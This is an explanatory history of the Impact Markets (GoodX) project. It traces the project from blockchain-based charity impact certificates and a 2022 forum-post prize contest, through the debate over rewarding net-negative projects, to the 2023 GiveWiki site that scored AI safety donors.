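# Impact Markets (GoodX), 2021 to 2024: from charity certificates to scoring AI safety donors

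## Where the idea came from and how the project began, 2021 to early 2022

Impact Markets was a project to build a market in the results of charitable work. Dawn Drescher and Dony Christie led it from 2021 with a few collaborators, under the company name GoodX. Investors would fund charitable projects at the start, and foundations would later buy the results at a price that rewarded investors who had chosen well. In 2023 the team turned the project into GiveWiki, a website that ranked AI safety projects (work meant to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm) by the track records of their donors. By 2024 development had stopped because the project lacked users and funders.

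The founders came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how money or work can do the most good. By Drescher's count, the movement had about half a dozen widely trusted funders. Such funders normally decide whether to support a project before the work begins. A grantmaker judges an applicant's plan and the people behind it, and the money is spent whether or not the project achieves anything. The team wanted funders to decide after the work was done.

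### How an impact certificate works

An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for the good that a defined charitable project does. Retroactive funding means paying for good results after someone has achieved them, and a foundation or donor that does this is a retroactive funder. In an impact market, seed investors fund projects at the start in return for a share of what retroactive funders later pay for the results, hoping to make a profit.

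In an invented example, a founder needs $10,000 to run a training course. She writes a certificate that describes the course and says who owns which part of the credit, sells 60% of it to a seed investor for the $10,000, and keeps 40%. If the course fails, the investor bears the loss instead of a foundation. If it goes well, a foundation that likes the result buys the whole certificate for $50,000, of which $30,000 goes to the investor and $20,000 to the founder. An investor who backs many such courses breaks even if one in three succeeds.

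In *Impact Markets*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the arrangement to venture capital. Charity founders sell shares in their projects, and "final oracular funders" take the place of the buyers who let a venture capitalist cash out. Unlike a start-up, which can eventually earn money from its customers, a charitable project of this sort earns nothing, so any return to investors has to come from the retroactive funder or from another investor who expects one to appear.

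### From Christiano's proposal to Drescher's

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the idea in a post that the EA Forum's *Certificate of impact* dates to 11 November 2014. Under his pricing rule, a person should pay as much for a valid certificate of a good deed as she would pay to make the deed happen. She would then be indifferent between spending $100 to do it herself and giving $100 to someone who already had, provided she ended up with the whole certificate either way. The buyers would be altruists, each trying to hold the collection of deeds they judged most valuable. Christiano did not much mind whether they kept track of certificates by word of mouth, on a bulletin board or on the bitcoin blockchain.

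The reading list in Hypercerts' *Papers, Articles, Presentations* includes later work on the idea. Christiano and Katja Grace published *The Impact Purchase* in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and Optimism, a project that builds on Ethereum, published *Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, which brought the principle of paying for results to crypto. Crypto developers had a practical reason to care, since they depend on shared software that anyone may use and nobody in particular has to pay for.

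Drescher combined the two ideas in a forum post, "Impact certificates on a blockchain". The post most likely dates from the summer of 2021, because it includes a plan for a curated gallery of recommended projects, and she recalls proposing a curated market "from the start, in Aug. 2021" in *Intellectual Turing Test Red-Teaming Impact Markets*, her dialogue with an imagined critic.

Her initial complaint was that donations are illiquid. She guessed that she had improved her giving about a hundredfold between 2012 and 2015, but she couldn't sell out of the causes she had backed earlier and move the money to better ones. Investors can profit from spotting a promising company early, and can also bet against a bad one, but donors who spot a promising charity early get no such reward. They therefore have less influence over the next funding decision than their record justifies. Tradable certificates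 were meant to solve both problems.

The legal side looked much harder than the technology. Creating tokens on the Solana blockchain cost cents, and setting up a market for them on Serum, a decentralized exchange, cost perhaps $100 to $200. Drescher counted it in Serum's favour that Sam Bankman-Fried, whose own exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, managed or advised it. But under the test that US federal courts use, a certificate bought in the hope of profiting from other people's efforts probably counts as a security, and registering one takes a year or more. Drescher lived in Switzerland, where the rules seemed looser, and had about $4,000 for legal advice that year. She considered three kinds of issuer: a charity selling shares in all its impact, a few employees selling shares in one project, or an outsider issuing a token for a whole field, such as AI safety, and donating portions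 of it to organizations in that field.

She also acknowledged the plan's weakest point, which was that without an established market, people had little reason to buy a certificate from anyone but the charity itself. She called this a chicken-and-egg problem and hoped that side uses, such as votes on a charity's decisions, would attract the first buyers. She also asked readers whether she was wasting her time, since few people in AI safety said a lack of liquidity was holding them back. One reader advised her to write directly to people who might buy in the range of $1 million to $10 million, because posting on the forum had never raised much for him. This was sound advice, since the rest of the design depended on such buyers.

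### The team and its first prototype

By early 2022 Drescher had collaborators. Rachel Shu and Dony Christie's *Crypto loves impact markets* (2022) credits the earlier certificate work to Christie, Drescher and Matt Brooks. Drescher also counted Kenny Bambridge among her partners. She did most of the writing and much of the theory. She had made grants through her own charity, which she redirected and then closed when she concluded that it was not the best use of its resources. Christie promoted the idea at effective altruism meetups in the San Francisco Bay Area, at conferences and in video calls. Brooks worked part-time while building another start-up.

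The first version of their site, impactcerts.com, was built during a weekend at ETHDenver, an Ethereum conference with a programming contest. CoinDesk's *ETHDenver Hackathon Finalists Take Aim at Adoption Barriers* (2022) reports that 30 finalists pitched for prizes of up to $5,000 and that the closing ceremony was on Sunday, 20 February. A team member announced the site on the forum within days, saying only that "we" had hacked it together. Brooks was probably one of the builders.

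That announcement was a reply to a crypto investor who had given about $40,000 to AI alignment work over the previous year and committed around $200,000 more over the next two. He had written that he planned to sell the impact of his successful grants once a market existed and spend the proceeds on more grants. So the team had a willing seller before it had a working market, but there were fewer willing buyers.

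The project's early blockchain experiment, a program on an Ethereum test network, used an unusual auction. The certificate always belonged to the highest bidder, the current owner could not refuse a sale, and the price could only go up. The issuer took a share of the profit each time the certificate changed hands. This meant a founder didn't have to choose the right moment to sell, but a large share would scare off speculators and a small one would bring in very little. The program also could not yet split a certificate among several owners, so a founder and an investor could not each hold a part, as they ordinarily would.

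GoodX was a Delaware public benefit corporation, a company that may make a profit but has a public purpose written into its charter. It sought its own investors, and in a 2023 talk published by GiveWiki, Drescher was still inviting angel and impact investors to get in touch. In early 2022 the team also asked for money on the forum. It said that $100,000 would let its members spend more time on the project, and that any sum between about $10,000 and $1 million would let them run experiments in which they bought results from real projects.

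### The case in "Toward Impact Markets"

The team set out its full argument in March 2022 in Drescher's *Toward Impact Markets*. In Christiano's original conception, an altruist valued holding a certificate as much as doing the deed. Drescher instead treated it as an ordinary contract, useful for recording who owned what share of a result and worth whatever money or good it brought its owner.

A contract of this kind has to be exact, and Drescher considered what that requires. A promise to publish a paper proving a stated result, with the co-author's half share written down, makes a good certificate, because a paper has clear owners and anyone can check that it exists. A certificate for handing out 1,000 vegan leaflets at a London station describes a concrete action but is more problematic. If a passer-by changes her diet, starts leafleting herself and later sells the credit for her own work,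 the two certificates will cover some of the same good. "I will do something for animal rights" is worthless as a certificate, since a buyer couldn't tell what she was buying or whether it would do harm. Drescher expected that independent auditors would eventually appear and catch people who sold the same result twice.

Her main argument is that a foundation that buys only after projects end can share the work of judging them with investors. A conference planned for next year may fail because the organizers fall out, book too late, or run into a pandemic. It may also take place as planned and do no good. Judging the first kind of risk takes knowledge of people and management, while judging the second takes knowledge of which interventions help. Once the conference is over, only the second kind remains. The foundation can therefore let investors, who may already know the organizers, pick the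 teams, and spend its own time on the minority of projects that succeeded.

Suppose, Drescher writes, that a funder needs a day to assess each proposed conference and that only one in five of those it picks goes well. It could then pay five times the cost of a grant for each success and be no worse off, with the days of assessment saved on top. She adds further savings and puts a figure on each:

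| Source of the gain | Claimed factor | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| No money spent on failures | 5 to 10 | The funder's advance picks succeed only once in five to ten tries |
| No need to judge the team | 2 | Judging teams takes half the evaluation time, and time is what the funder lacks |
| Paying later | 1.5 | The money earns a return while it waits |
| Keeping reserves in certificates instead of company shares | 1 to 20 | Certificates can be resold, and do good in the meantime |

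In the summary of the forum essay, which she revised after first publishing it, Drescher put the total gain at one or two orders of magnitude for "hits-based" funders, those who accept many failures for the sake of a few large successes. The summary of an earlier draft has no such figure, though the separate estimates are the same. The first three factors multiply to between 15 and 30, or one order of magnitude. A second would have to come from the last factor, which Drescher marked with a question mark and which adds nothing at its lower end. She also cited another estimate of 60 to 11,000 times, with 500 in the median case, a range too wide to be of much use as a forecast.

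The smaller factors are also weakly supported. The essay assumes a return of 10% a year, at which a gain of 1.5 takes more than four years, but its examples run for about one. The factor of 2 counts working days as though they were grant money. If a foundation spends far more on grants than on the salaries of the people who assess them, halving the assessment work will not let it pay twice as much.

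The largest difficulty is with the factor of 5 to 10, because somebody still has to pay for the failures. In the training course example, a foundation that picks winners one time in five spends $50,000 on five grants for every good course, the same amount it pays for the certificate. An investor with no better judgement also spends $50,000 on five courses, gets $30,000 back, and is soon out of the market. Even if the founder kept no share, the investor would only break even. The certificate saves the foundation's staff some work, but it saves money only if investors pick better than the foundation would have.

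Drescher thought they might, because investors are numerous and scattered across countries, languages and professions, and many founders have a possible backer among their friends while very few know anyone at a major foundation. Someone who has shared a flat with a founder for three years knows things that no application form will reveal. This argument is plausible for small, unproven projects. Drescher did not extend it to areas where success rates of 80 or 90% are common, because she thought investors there have too little private knowledge to profit from. Her worked example was a bednet distribution by the Against Malaria Foundation, which she acknowledged was probably a poor fit because it was so safe.

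The plan also depended on retroactive funders whom investors found credible. According to the essay, these funders should commit firmly to a budget, explain what kinds of results they wanted, and give a few years' notice before they stopped buying. In March 2022, no large foundation had promised the team any of this. An investor deciding whether to pay for a course had to guess both whether it would succeed and whether anyone would then buy the results.

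Much of the essay is about what might go wrong if the market did work, above all that it could reward reckless projects that happened to turn out well. To prevent this, Drescher proposed a rule she called attributed impact. The team later said that it had spent June 2021 to March 2022 "almost exclusively thinking about the downsides". The weekend in Denver was an exception, but the space the essay gives to risks supports the statement. By late March, Drescher thought the theoretical question of whether such markets were desirable at all was settled for the time being. She wanted to start buying things, beginning with comments and posts on the forum.

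## The first market and the objection to it, 2022

Within about two months the team was ready to buy posts on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. It launched the first version of its online marketplace in May 2022 and used it to run a prize contest. Dony Christie posted the announcement, written with Drescher and Brooks. The team and any interested funders would spend about $10,000 on the impact of good posts, and the team estimated at least a 90% chance of spending it all. The team was also receiving an investment recommended through a regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund, a large effective-altruist grantmaker.

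Issuing a certificate took a minute or two. An author submitted a post to the team's site and could leave the description blank until a buyer showed interest. The certificate covered only the post, so someone who wrote about a project she had launched could not also sell the credit for the project. Posts from May and June qualified, so authors could enter work they had published before the contest began.

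The contest had no seed investors, so it was an ordinary prize competition in which the winners sold a share of their credit. The announcement warned authors against taking money in advance or promising anyone a future profit, since either might break securities law.

Drescher, Christie and Brooks planned to judge the entries with the Utility Function Extractor, a tool in which a judge enters how many times more she values one item than another. Drescher found that she was working out her answers from a rough number she already had in mind for each post, so she put those numbers straight into a spreadsheet. The final judges, whom Drescher did not name, averaged their scores and set prices by estimating what it would cost to commission a post of similar quality.

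Drescher's *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* reports 20 valid entries. Only three were new, though the team had expected about 40% to be. The team chose nine posts, on subjects including European factories for plant-based meat and the training of health workers to prevent newborn deaths, and offered to buy 20% of each. Most of the authors accepted, and one bargained the price up. The team divided its shares equally with Austin Chen of Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company. Drescher published the individual sums as an image, and her text doesn't give the total paid or the number of refusals. If the budget was still about $10,000, the average offer was about $1,100, and the team valued the nine posts at roughly $50,000 altogether.

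Drescher was fairly sure that the contest had caused the three new posts, but the other 17 would have existed without it. She concluded that a market needs seed investment, partly because an author who sells a share cheaply before starting work shows that she needs the money. Her conclusion is reasonable, but there were few new posts partly because the rules allowed older ones. If the team had accepted only posts from June, every entry would have been new, but that would not have proved that the prize prompted any of them. By April 2023 the certificates on the site were "merely an archive", according to *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*.

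### Why a market might pay for harmful projects

While the contest was still open, *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) argued that launching an impact market would probably do more harm than good. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributed the post to Owen Cotton-Barratt and a forum user called Ofer. Cotton-Barratt knew the design well because he had worked with Drescher on rules for writing certificates.

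The objection starts from the fact that a certificate's price cannot fall below zero. Nobody buys the certificate of a project that achieved nothing or one that did terrible harm, so the owner loses the same amount in both cases. An investor who cares only about money will therefore consider the chance of success and the size of the reward, and ignore how bad a failure would be.

In a hypothetical case, a project has a 10% chance of doing good worth 100 and a 90% chance of doing harm worth 50, and a retroactive funder would pay the full value of a success.

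| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the world | What the certificate pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | +100 | 100 |
| Failure | 90% | -50 | 0 |
| Expected value | | -35 | 10 |

Anyone who can fund the project for less than 10 expects to profit, even if everyone in the market agrees that the project is a bad idea. Drescher had already called this problem the "distribution mismatch", because the range of possible profits does not match the range of possible effects.

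The critics' next premise is that a certificate's price depends on the most that any future funder will pay. One careless foundation can therefore keep the price up even if ten careful ones refuse to buy. Ordinary grantmaking has a similar weakness, since a bad project needs only one willing funder. But that funder has to believe in the project beforehand, whereas a retroactive funder may see only a risky project that turned out well.

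They worried most about work on human-made risks to humanity's survival and efforts to expand effective altruism. Projects in these areas can do a lot of damage by accident, for instance by publicizing dangerous information or intensifying competition between AI companies.

One commenter compared impact markets to limited liability companies, whose shareholders also collect the gains but don't bear the worst losses. Alexander thought charities should be held to a higher standard than businesses because they are trying to improve the world. Another participant pointed out a practical difference, which is that it is usually hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a project meant to prevent a catastrophe helped. A market that pays for apparent success would therefore reward such projects on poor evidence.

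### The team's safeguards

Drescher drafted the team's reply. She accepted that the risks were real but thought that abandoning impact markets over them would be like abandoning self-driving cars because someone can tamper with street signs. Ofer answered that a better comparison would be a car that risked a terrible accident to reach its destination sooner. The team had several safeguards in mind, and Ofer disputed most of them.

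The main one was attributed impact, the rule for what a certificate counts as having achieved. Version 0.3 of Drescher's definition described impact as "the gains from moral trade achieved by a set of actions". Moral trade is a compromise between people with different values that leaves each side better off by its own standards. Drescher added that "we value actions positively only if they were robustly positive in anticipation".

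Under the rest of the definition, a buyer has to consider everyone affected, regardless of species or when they live, and credit the people whom ordinary social norms hold responsible. The buyer compares the result with what would normally have happened, so that nobody can threaten an attack and then sell the credit for calling it off. The seller has to argue that the project meets these conditions.

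A buyer who follows the rule estimates the project's value as it would have looked before the work began, estimates it again with hindsight, and uses the lower figure. The first estimate for the project in the table is -35, so its certificate is worthless even if the gamble succeeds. If every buyer made these estimates accurately and followed the rule, the incentive to fund such projects would disappear.

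Ofer thought future funders would pick up the simple rule of buying whatever they liked. The contest announcement had promised to "Pay for outcomes, not for promises" and had put attributed impact under a heading for less important details. Drescher replied that people would ignore a long and complicated announcement, just as nobody would shop for groceries if they first had to understand the supply chain. She confirmed that the team would pay no more for a post than its expected value before it was written. But she acknowledged that the team's longer explanations got very little engagement, which supports Ofer's view.

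Even a modest chance of a careless buyer preserves much of the incentive. If investors think it 50% likely that some later funder will skip the first estimate, the certificate in the example is worth 5 instead of 10, and a project that costs 3 is still profitable. Careful buyers can also misjudge a project, because a gamble that has paid off tends to look safer than it was. Phil Trammell suggested letting people bet on a project's value before it began, so that a buyer could later check the original odds.

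Attributed impact also requires funders to do some of the work that the market was supposed to save them. Alexander noted that the whole point of the market was that funders would no longer have to judge plans, but he thought that spotting a possible harm was at least somewhat easier than predicting success.

The second safeguard was curation. The team offered to read every certificate and could limit the market to invited sellers and buyers. Some evidence suggests this worked on a small scale. Drescher spent a few extra hours assessing the safety of one contest entry and decided it was probably beneficial, then excluded another because she leaned towards thinking it harmful. Ofer had wanted the contest to bar posts on AI and biological risks, since a forum post can spread dangerous information. Drescher thought this excessive because earlier contests had taken fewer precautions without any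 obvious disaster. Ofer replied that judges in those contests assessed posts soon after publication, while a certificate might pay out years later for a result nobody could have foreseen.

The team could also hide or delete a certificate, or shut down the whole site, because it controlled the server. This would stop a dangerous certificate from trading there, but it could not undo harm the project had already done or stop a funder from paying the project's backers directly. The power was probably also temporary. In March Drescher had written that a blockchain market would be "the culmination of our efforts one day", and the critics were especially worried about markets that nobody could shut down.

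Finally, the team hoped to recruit responsible retroactive funders who would publicly commit to attributed impact and set the norm for everyone else. The team could not keep other funders out, but Drescher replied that anyone with money and a large Twitter following could already reward dangerous work. She compared the marketplace to a bazaar that needs only enough security to make thieves prefer to sell elsewhere. She also doubted that many investors would put much money into a project on the chance that an unknown buyer would later want it.

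The last point was persuasive in 2022, when investors could hardly count on even the careful funders. The bazaar comparison is weaker. As Ofer pointed out, there was no large market in retroactive rewards for work on catastrophic risks, so a new one could tempt people who would otherwise never have faced the incentive. They might be ordinary investors responding to a price rather than people who resemble thieves.

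Drescher conceded some of this in *Intellectual Turing Test Red-Teaming Impact Markets*, where she imagines Ofer as the critic. She had proposed that AI companies that became enormously rich could one day reward projects that the market's regular funders had already bought. The critic asks what would stop a reckless company from using the same mechanism to reward whatever it liked. She answers "Nothing" and suggests keeping the idea private.

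### Collateral and insurance

Readers of the objection looked for ways to make owners pay for harm. One commenter, Harsimony, proposed that everyone seeking retroactive funding put down a deposit, which a funder could destroy if the project proved harmful. If the project in the table cost 5, its backers would expect a profit of 5, and a deposit of 6 with a 90% chance of forfeiture would wipe that out. But most people could not come close to affording a deposit large enough to cover a catastrophe, and somebody would have to estimate the possible harm in advance to set the amount.

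Another commenter, crediting someone named Stefan, preferred compulsory insurance. The seller would buy a policy that covered the full cost of any harm, as judged afterwards by a trusted board. Insurers would then have a reason to estimate the risk accurately beforehand. A fair premium for the invented project would be 45 (90% of 50), but the certificate's expected payout would be only 10, so no investor would fund it.

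This comes closer to solving the problem than attributed impact does, because the owner bears the expected cost of the harm even if a careless funder later overpays for a success. It would still need competent judges and insurers able to pay after a disaster. Another commenter worried that traders would move to a rival market that required no deposits, but others doubted that charities and altruistic buyers would follow them. Drescher loved the insurance idea and thought it might also give auditors a reason to check certificates.

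Short selling, or betting that a price will fall, would not help. A commenter gave the example of a harmful project with a 10% chance of a success worth $1 million. Its certificate is worth $100,000 in expectation, so anyone who shorts it below that price expects to lose money, however bad the project is for the world.

### Who should pay for the market itself

The critics applied the same argument to the team. People who built impact markets and could later sell the credit for that work would profit if the markets turned out well but lose little if they did great harm. They would also be making difficult safety decisions, such as whom to admit as a funder. The critics wanted donors to pay for this work only in advance, and retroactive funders to promise not to buy the credit for it, at least until someone had solved the problem of harmful projects. They also wanted broad agreement among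 effective altruists before anyone launched a market. Otherwise the most optimistic group could go ahead alone, even if everyone else thought it unwise.

The worry had some basis, since Drescher had ended one of her own posts about market design by giving Christie 1% of its impact and claiming the rest. Christie personally agreed with the general idea of not selling credit for work on impact markets, probably for years or decades and perhaps forever. The team promised only that it would never enter its own certificates in a contest it was judging, though it was open to staying out of other contests if that was the consensus. It opposed a complete ban because it wanted to reward people who found and fixed problems with the market.

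The team pointed out that it had launched before anyone proposed requiring agreement, and said it would welcome a way to measure consensus before the next round. It offered both critics places on a curation committee, planned a working group on risks, and decided not to hold another contest in July, but did not stop the one already under way.

### Alexander's survey and Drescher's answer

In July 2022 Alexander, who hoped to run his own grants programme through an impact market, compared the possible designs on Astral Codex Ten. He classed the forum contest as simple retroactive funding, which was easy to run but didn't help projects get funded at the start. He thought it would at best encourage a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway.

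He preferred to sell shares under an assurance contract, in which investors pay only if their pledges cover the project's full cost. If a charity needs $500,000 to build a medicine factory and raises only $400,000, the money is useless, and nobody wants to have invested. He expected the first investors to be fairly ordinary people with high incomes, and wanted the final buyers to be a few very large foundations.

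Drescher replied in a comment comparing GoodX's plans with these options. Its certificates would also be divisible into shares, but the team had not prioritized assurance contracts. GoodX would begin without cryptocurrency and sell a separate certificate for each stage of a growing project. She said the design was close to the one Alexander called "Maximum Capitalism", in which founders may sell as much of their credit as they like and keep any profit. Founders who sold all their credit could still tell people that they had done the work.

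GoodX would initially rely mainly on a fixed pot of money that funders had committed in advance. Alexander had pointed out that if investors put $10 million into projects competing for a $1 million pot, they would get back only 10% on average. Drescher answered that investors would trust their own judgement of what the funder wanted, and that early buyers would pay less. This might explain why a confident investor would still take part, but it would not make the pot larger. A limit on total investment, which Alexander also considered, deals with the problem more directly.

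Drescher's main selling point was still that altruists are more likely to know an investor than a trusted funder, and she now illustrated it with numbers. A foundation might give a stranger's project a 10% chance of success, while an investor who knew the founder might reasonably give it 20% and might also be able to help her cut costs. The foundation and the investor could then agree on a price that saved the foundation money and earned the investor a profit.

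She also illustrated this with made-up figures. A foundation that gives $10,000 each to 100 projects spends $1 million to get ten successes. It could instead pay $80,000 for each of ten successes, $800,000 in all, with half going to founders and half to investors. But at a 20% success rate, investors would have to back 50 projects to get those ten successes. At $10,000 each, they would spend $500,000 and get $400,000 back. To break even, they would need 25% of their picks to succeed, or projects that cost no more than $8,000 each.

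## The turn to donor scores and AI safety, 2023

In January 2023 the team began building a site that didn't use certificates. Donors would record their donations to each project, experts would rate the projects afterwards, and donors who had backed good projects early would gain influence over the site's recommendations. Nobody would profit from it, at least at first.

### What stopped the certificates

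Drescher gave the reasons in *A Fresh FAQ on Impact Markets*, dated 6 April 2023. In the United States, only accredited investors, who must meet a wealth or income test, could legally trade certificates with one another. If GoodX brought them together, it risked breaking the rules for broker-dealers, the firms that arrange securities trades. Drescher expected legal fees of more than $100,000 for the American market alone, with no guarantee of success, and the team found no expert on cross-border trades.

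Few founders would commit to the exact terms a certificate needed without a strong promise of funding, which the team could not offer. In several months of outreach, the team had found two interested funders, one of them Scott Alexander, but both lost most of their money with the FTX Future Fund.

Drescher also doubted that individual certificates could ever trade actively. Most projects would need $10,000 to $100,000 to start, and even the best would rarely be worth more than $1 million to $10 million in total. That is enough for an auction but too little for a continuous market with buyers and sellers always on hand.

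The shortage of buyers was probably the more basic problem. Manifund, another platform for retroactive funding, let investors trade shares in projects in 2023, so the law did not rule out every version of the idea. A company with committed buyers could have justified a large legal bill, but GoodX would have spent $100,000 to open a market with almost no buyers.

### The carbon-credit model

The team took carbon credits as its new model. An auditor checks how much carbon dioxide a project has kept out of the air, and the project receives a matching number of credits. Buyers trade the credits and can ignore the individual projects. GoodX hoped to create "impact credits" that would work the same way for any kind of good. One company could then settle the legal questions once for everybody, and all the trading would happen in one larger market.

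The plan had three phases. At first the site would only score donors. Donors with high scores would later receive impact credits, a form of play money they could pass to others on the site, so that proven donors would gradually replace prize-givers in deciding what to reward. Finally, people would sell the credits for dollars, and the team wanted the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of commodity derivatives, to approve this. The team meant to introduce the play money once it had about 100 monthly active users, but it built only the scores. GiveWiki's front page, *Your Crowdsourced Charity Evaluator*, still presents the play money, renamed the Wiki Credit, as a plan.

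Drescher justified starting with scores by pointing to AngelList, where people invest in start-ups, often by following more experienced investors. Followers take a rise in a start-up's valuation as a sign of quality. She reasoned that if a valuation works mainly as a score, a charity site can publish a score without involving money. AngelList had a letter from the US securities regulator that spared it from registering as a broker-dealer, and GoodX did not expect to get a similar letter.

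Scores were legally simple, but switching to them meant giving up the profit-seeking investors the earlier argument depended on. Under the certificate plan, investors paid for the failures and hoped to recover the money from the successes. Donors on the new site paid for both and got nothing back unless a funder chose to offer them a prize or a budget to give away. The change also greatly weakened the critics' 2022 objection, because a reckless project that happened to succeed could no longer make its backers rich.

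Linda Linsefors, commenting on Drescher and Colbourn's *Play Regrantor*, a forum post of 17 May 2023, asked whether this was still an impact market, since it looked to her like a fundraising platform. Drescher suggested the term "impact aggregator", by analogy with Metaculus, a forecasting site that combines people's predictions without any trading. She wrote that the team had considered a separate name, but it seemed unwise to drop the word "market" and perhaps bring it back a year later.

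### Why AI safety

The team dropped the word within five months anyway. In *The Retroactive Funding Landscape* (2023), posted on 29 September, Drescher called the project AI Safety Impact Markets, and in October the team renamed it the AI Safety GiveWiki. Some older pages now use the new name. The April FAQ is now titled *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, and the team's blog lists a talk from that autumn as "AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)".

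In April the site had been open to projects from every field, with a preference for work on the risks of human extinction and of suffering on a vast scale. In the talk published by GiveWiki, Drescher described a gap in the funding of small projects. A large foundation such as Open Philanthropy could justify the effort of researching a grant of $1 million, and possibly one of $100,000. It made fewer grants below $50,000, because investigating an unfamiliar founder took too much effort for so small a sum. Venture capital firms have the same trouble with very young companies, which depend on friends, relatives and business angels for their first $100,000. Drescher said that AI safety projects were struggling to raise even $2,000, and she wanted to organize the charitable equivalent of business angels.

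Individual donors, like the investors in the earlier plan, were spread widely enough to fill the gap. People in about 100 countries had taken Giving What We Can's pledge to donate part of their income. But many of the wealthiest donors could spend only a few hours a year choosing where to give, while someone employed in the field might spend a thousand times as long on relevant questions at work. GiveWiki would let busy donors follow the knowledgeable ones, whom it called project scouts. The incentive for scouts was that a $100 donation to an unknown organization might attract far larger sums from people who trusted their judgement.

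This argument applies to any field, since small projects everywhere fall below a foundation's threshold. Drescher later called the restriction to AI safety rather artificial. But it gave the site a clearly defined audience, and the team knew enough people in the field to recruit evaluators. She also had contacts in animal rights, but that field already had a charity evaluator and AI safety had none.

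### How the scores worked

A project could be a single paper, a course or a whole organization. A donor entered the date and amount of each gift, and the charity could reject a false claim. After a project finished or reached a milestone, evaluators would rate it.

To work out the donor scores, the site first divided the credit for each project among its donors, with larger shares for those who had given earlier or given more. Only the order of the donations counted, so it made no difference whether a day or a year separated the first from the second. The site then multiplied each donor's share by the evaluators' score for the project and added up the results:

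*donor score = sum over all projects of (donor's share of the credit × project's evaluation score)*

The FAQ describes these steps in words and gives no formula for the shares.

Drescher's example in the talk has two invented projects with three donors each. Alex is the first to support Antiviral Algae, Avery follows on the second day, and Ash gives a large sum on the third. Ryan is the first to support Rainwater Refinement, Rowan comes next, and River gives the most. Evaluators later award Antiviral Algae 200 points and Rainwater Refinement 100. Ash finishes top of the donor ranking and Alex second. The shares in this table are made up, but they produce the same top two:

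| Donor | Project | Gift | Share of credit | Donor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Antiviral Algae | Largest | 45% | 90 |
| Alex | Antiviral Algae | First | 35% | 70 |
| River | Rainwater Refinement | Largest | 45% | 45 |
| Avery | Antiviral Algae | Neither | 20% | 40 |
| Ryan | Rainwater Refinement | First | 35% | 35 |
| Rowan | Rainwater Refinement | Neither | 20% | 20 |

With these figures, Avery scores higher than Ryan, who discovered the weaker project, even though Avery was neither early nor especially generous. The score of anyone who had given to both projects would be the sum of their two results.

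The site used the donor ranking to recommend projects that were still raising money. A project's support score depended on how large and how early its donations were, and on each donor's rank. Drescher used the rank rather than the donor score because she assumed that wealth is far more concentrated than expertise and did not want the richest donors to outweigh the rest. If the weights run from 92 for the first of 92 donors down to 1 for the last, the tenth donor counts for 83, even if the first has a score a thousand times higher. The correction was only partial, because the size of each donation also counted directly towards a project's support score.

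The team also worried that one large, early gift to an outstanding project could keep a donor at the top for years. It tried a version of the donor score that ignored the size of donations and another that counted only donations from the past year.

### Budgets and money

To attract scouts, the team published the combined annual budgets of donors who had expressed interest in using the site. The total rose from $250,000 in May 2023 to $391,000 from 38 donors at the start of October, $614,401 from about 50 donors at the end of that month, and $700,000 in November.

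None of these figures measures money that the site moved. In May, the subtitle of *Play Regrantor* on the team's blog described $200,000 of the total as "non-binding expressions of interest". The other $50,000 was a firm commitment from Greg Colbourn, the post's co-author, to projects that sought a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Registering interest took about a minute, so the growth shows some goodwill towards the idea but very little about how donors would behave. In October the team told potential scouts that they might redirect a fraction of the $614,401, "probably < 10%", or less than about $61,000.

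Replying to a critic on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Drescher estimated that if 10% of the $391,000 came through, about 50 projects would get an average of less than $1,000 each, though the best might get $10,000 or more. She thought such sums were barely enough to get a founder to spend five minutes posting an existing proposal, and she had posted some of the projects herself.

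### The evaluation behind the November list

On 11 November 2023, Drescher reported on the site's third round of evaluations in *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023*. In earlier rounds, three people had been able to agree on the evaluations in a call. This time the team recruited ten outside evaluators, including Linsefors, though some people on its list had no time to take part. They mainly considered projects with annual budgets in the tens or low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

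The team first asked evaluators to rate individual outputs, such as papers, podcast episodes and events, but there were far too many to cover. After eight weeks, only ten outputs had ratings from more than one person, and only two had ratings from more than two. One evaluator had judged a social event at a machine-learning conference to be about 300 times as valuable as the online video used as a reference point. Two organizations came out well ahead based on one or two opinions, and Drescher decided not to use the scores.

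She fell back on a simpler exercise, in which each evaluator divided 1,000 credits among whole projects in proportion to their impact. The credits were only for rating, and nobody could spend them. In keeping with attributed impact, the instructions told evaluators not to reward unforeseeable luck. Evaluators also had to consider whether someone else would have done similar work anyway, and to ignore each project's cost.

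Drescher had no cost data, and she argued that donors to an overpriced project had already lost out, since they could have used the money elsewhere. Her argument is reasonable for donor scores, because someone who gives $10,000 gets a smaller share of the credit for an expensive project than for a cheap one. It does not help someone deciding where to give next, who needs to know what the money will buy.

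Evaluators also had no way to mark a project as harmful with a fixed budget of credits, although the April FAQ had suggested asking how much they would pay to undo such a project. One evaluator worried that a code generation paper by FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, had done harm by helping to make AI more capable. FAR AI still received the most credits of any project.

Forum user calebp was unsure what the ranking meant, and asked whether FAR AI had really been about as impactful over the past year as AI Safety Events, which ran gatherings at conferences. Drescher said this was a fair reading of the credits, except that the events were from 2022. But she advised against focusing on the credits, which served mainly to establish the donors' track records. The actual recommendations were the support scores, which she described as a measure of endorsement.

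The two sets of figures had little in common:

| Project | Evaluators' credits | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | 1,768 | 213 |
| AI Safety Events | 1,457 | Not among the recommendations |
| Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research | 842 | Over 200 |
| AI Safety Support | 695 | 212 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | 490 | 213 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 96 | Over 200 |

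The evaluators gave FAR AI about 18 times as many credits as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which came last of the 21 projects they rated. In the support ranking, the two projects differed by at most about 6%. AI Safety Events was not among the recommended projects because the site had too few records of donations to it.

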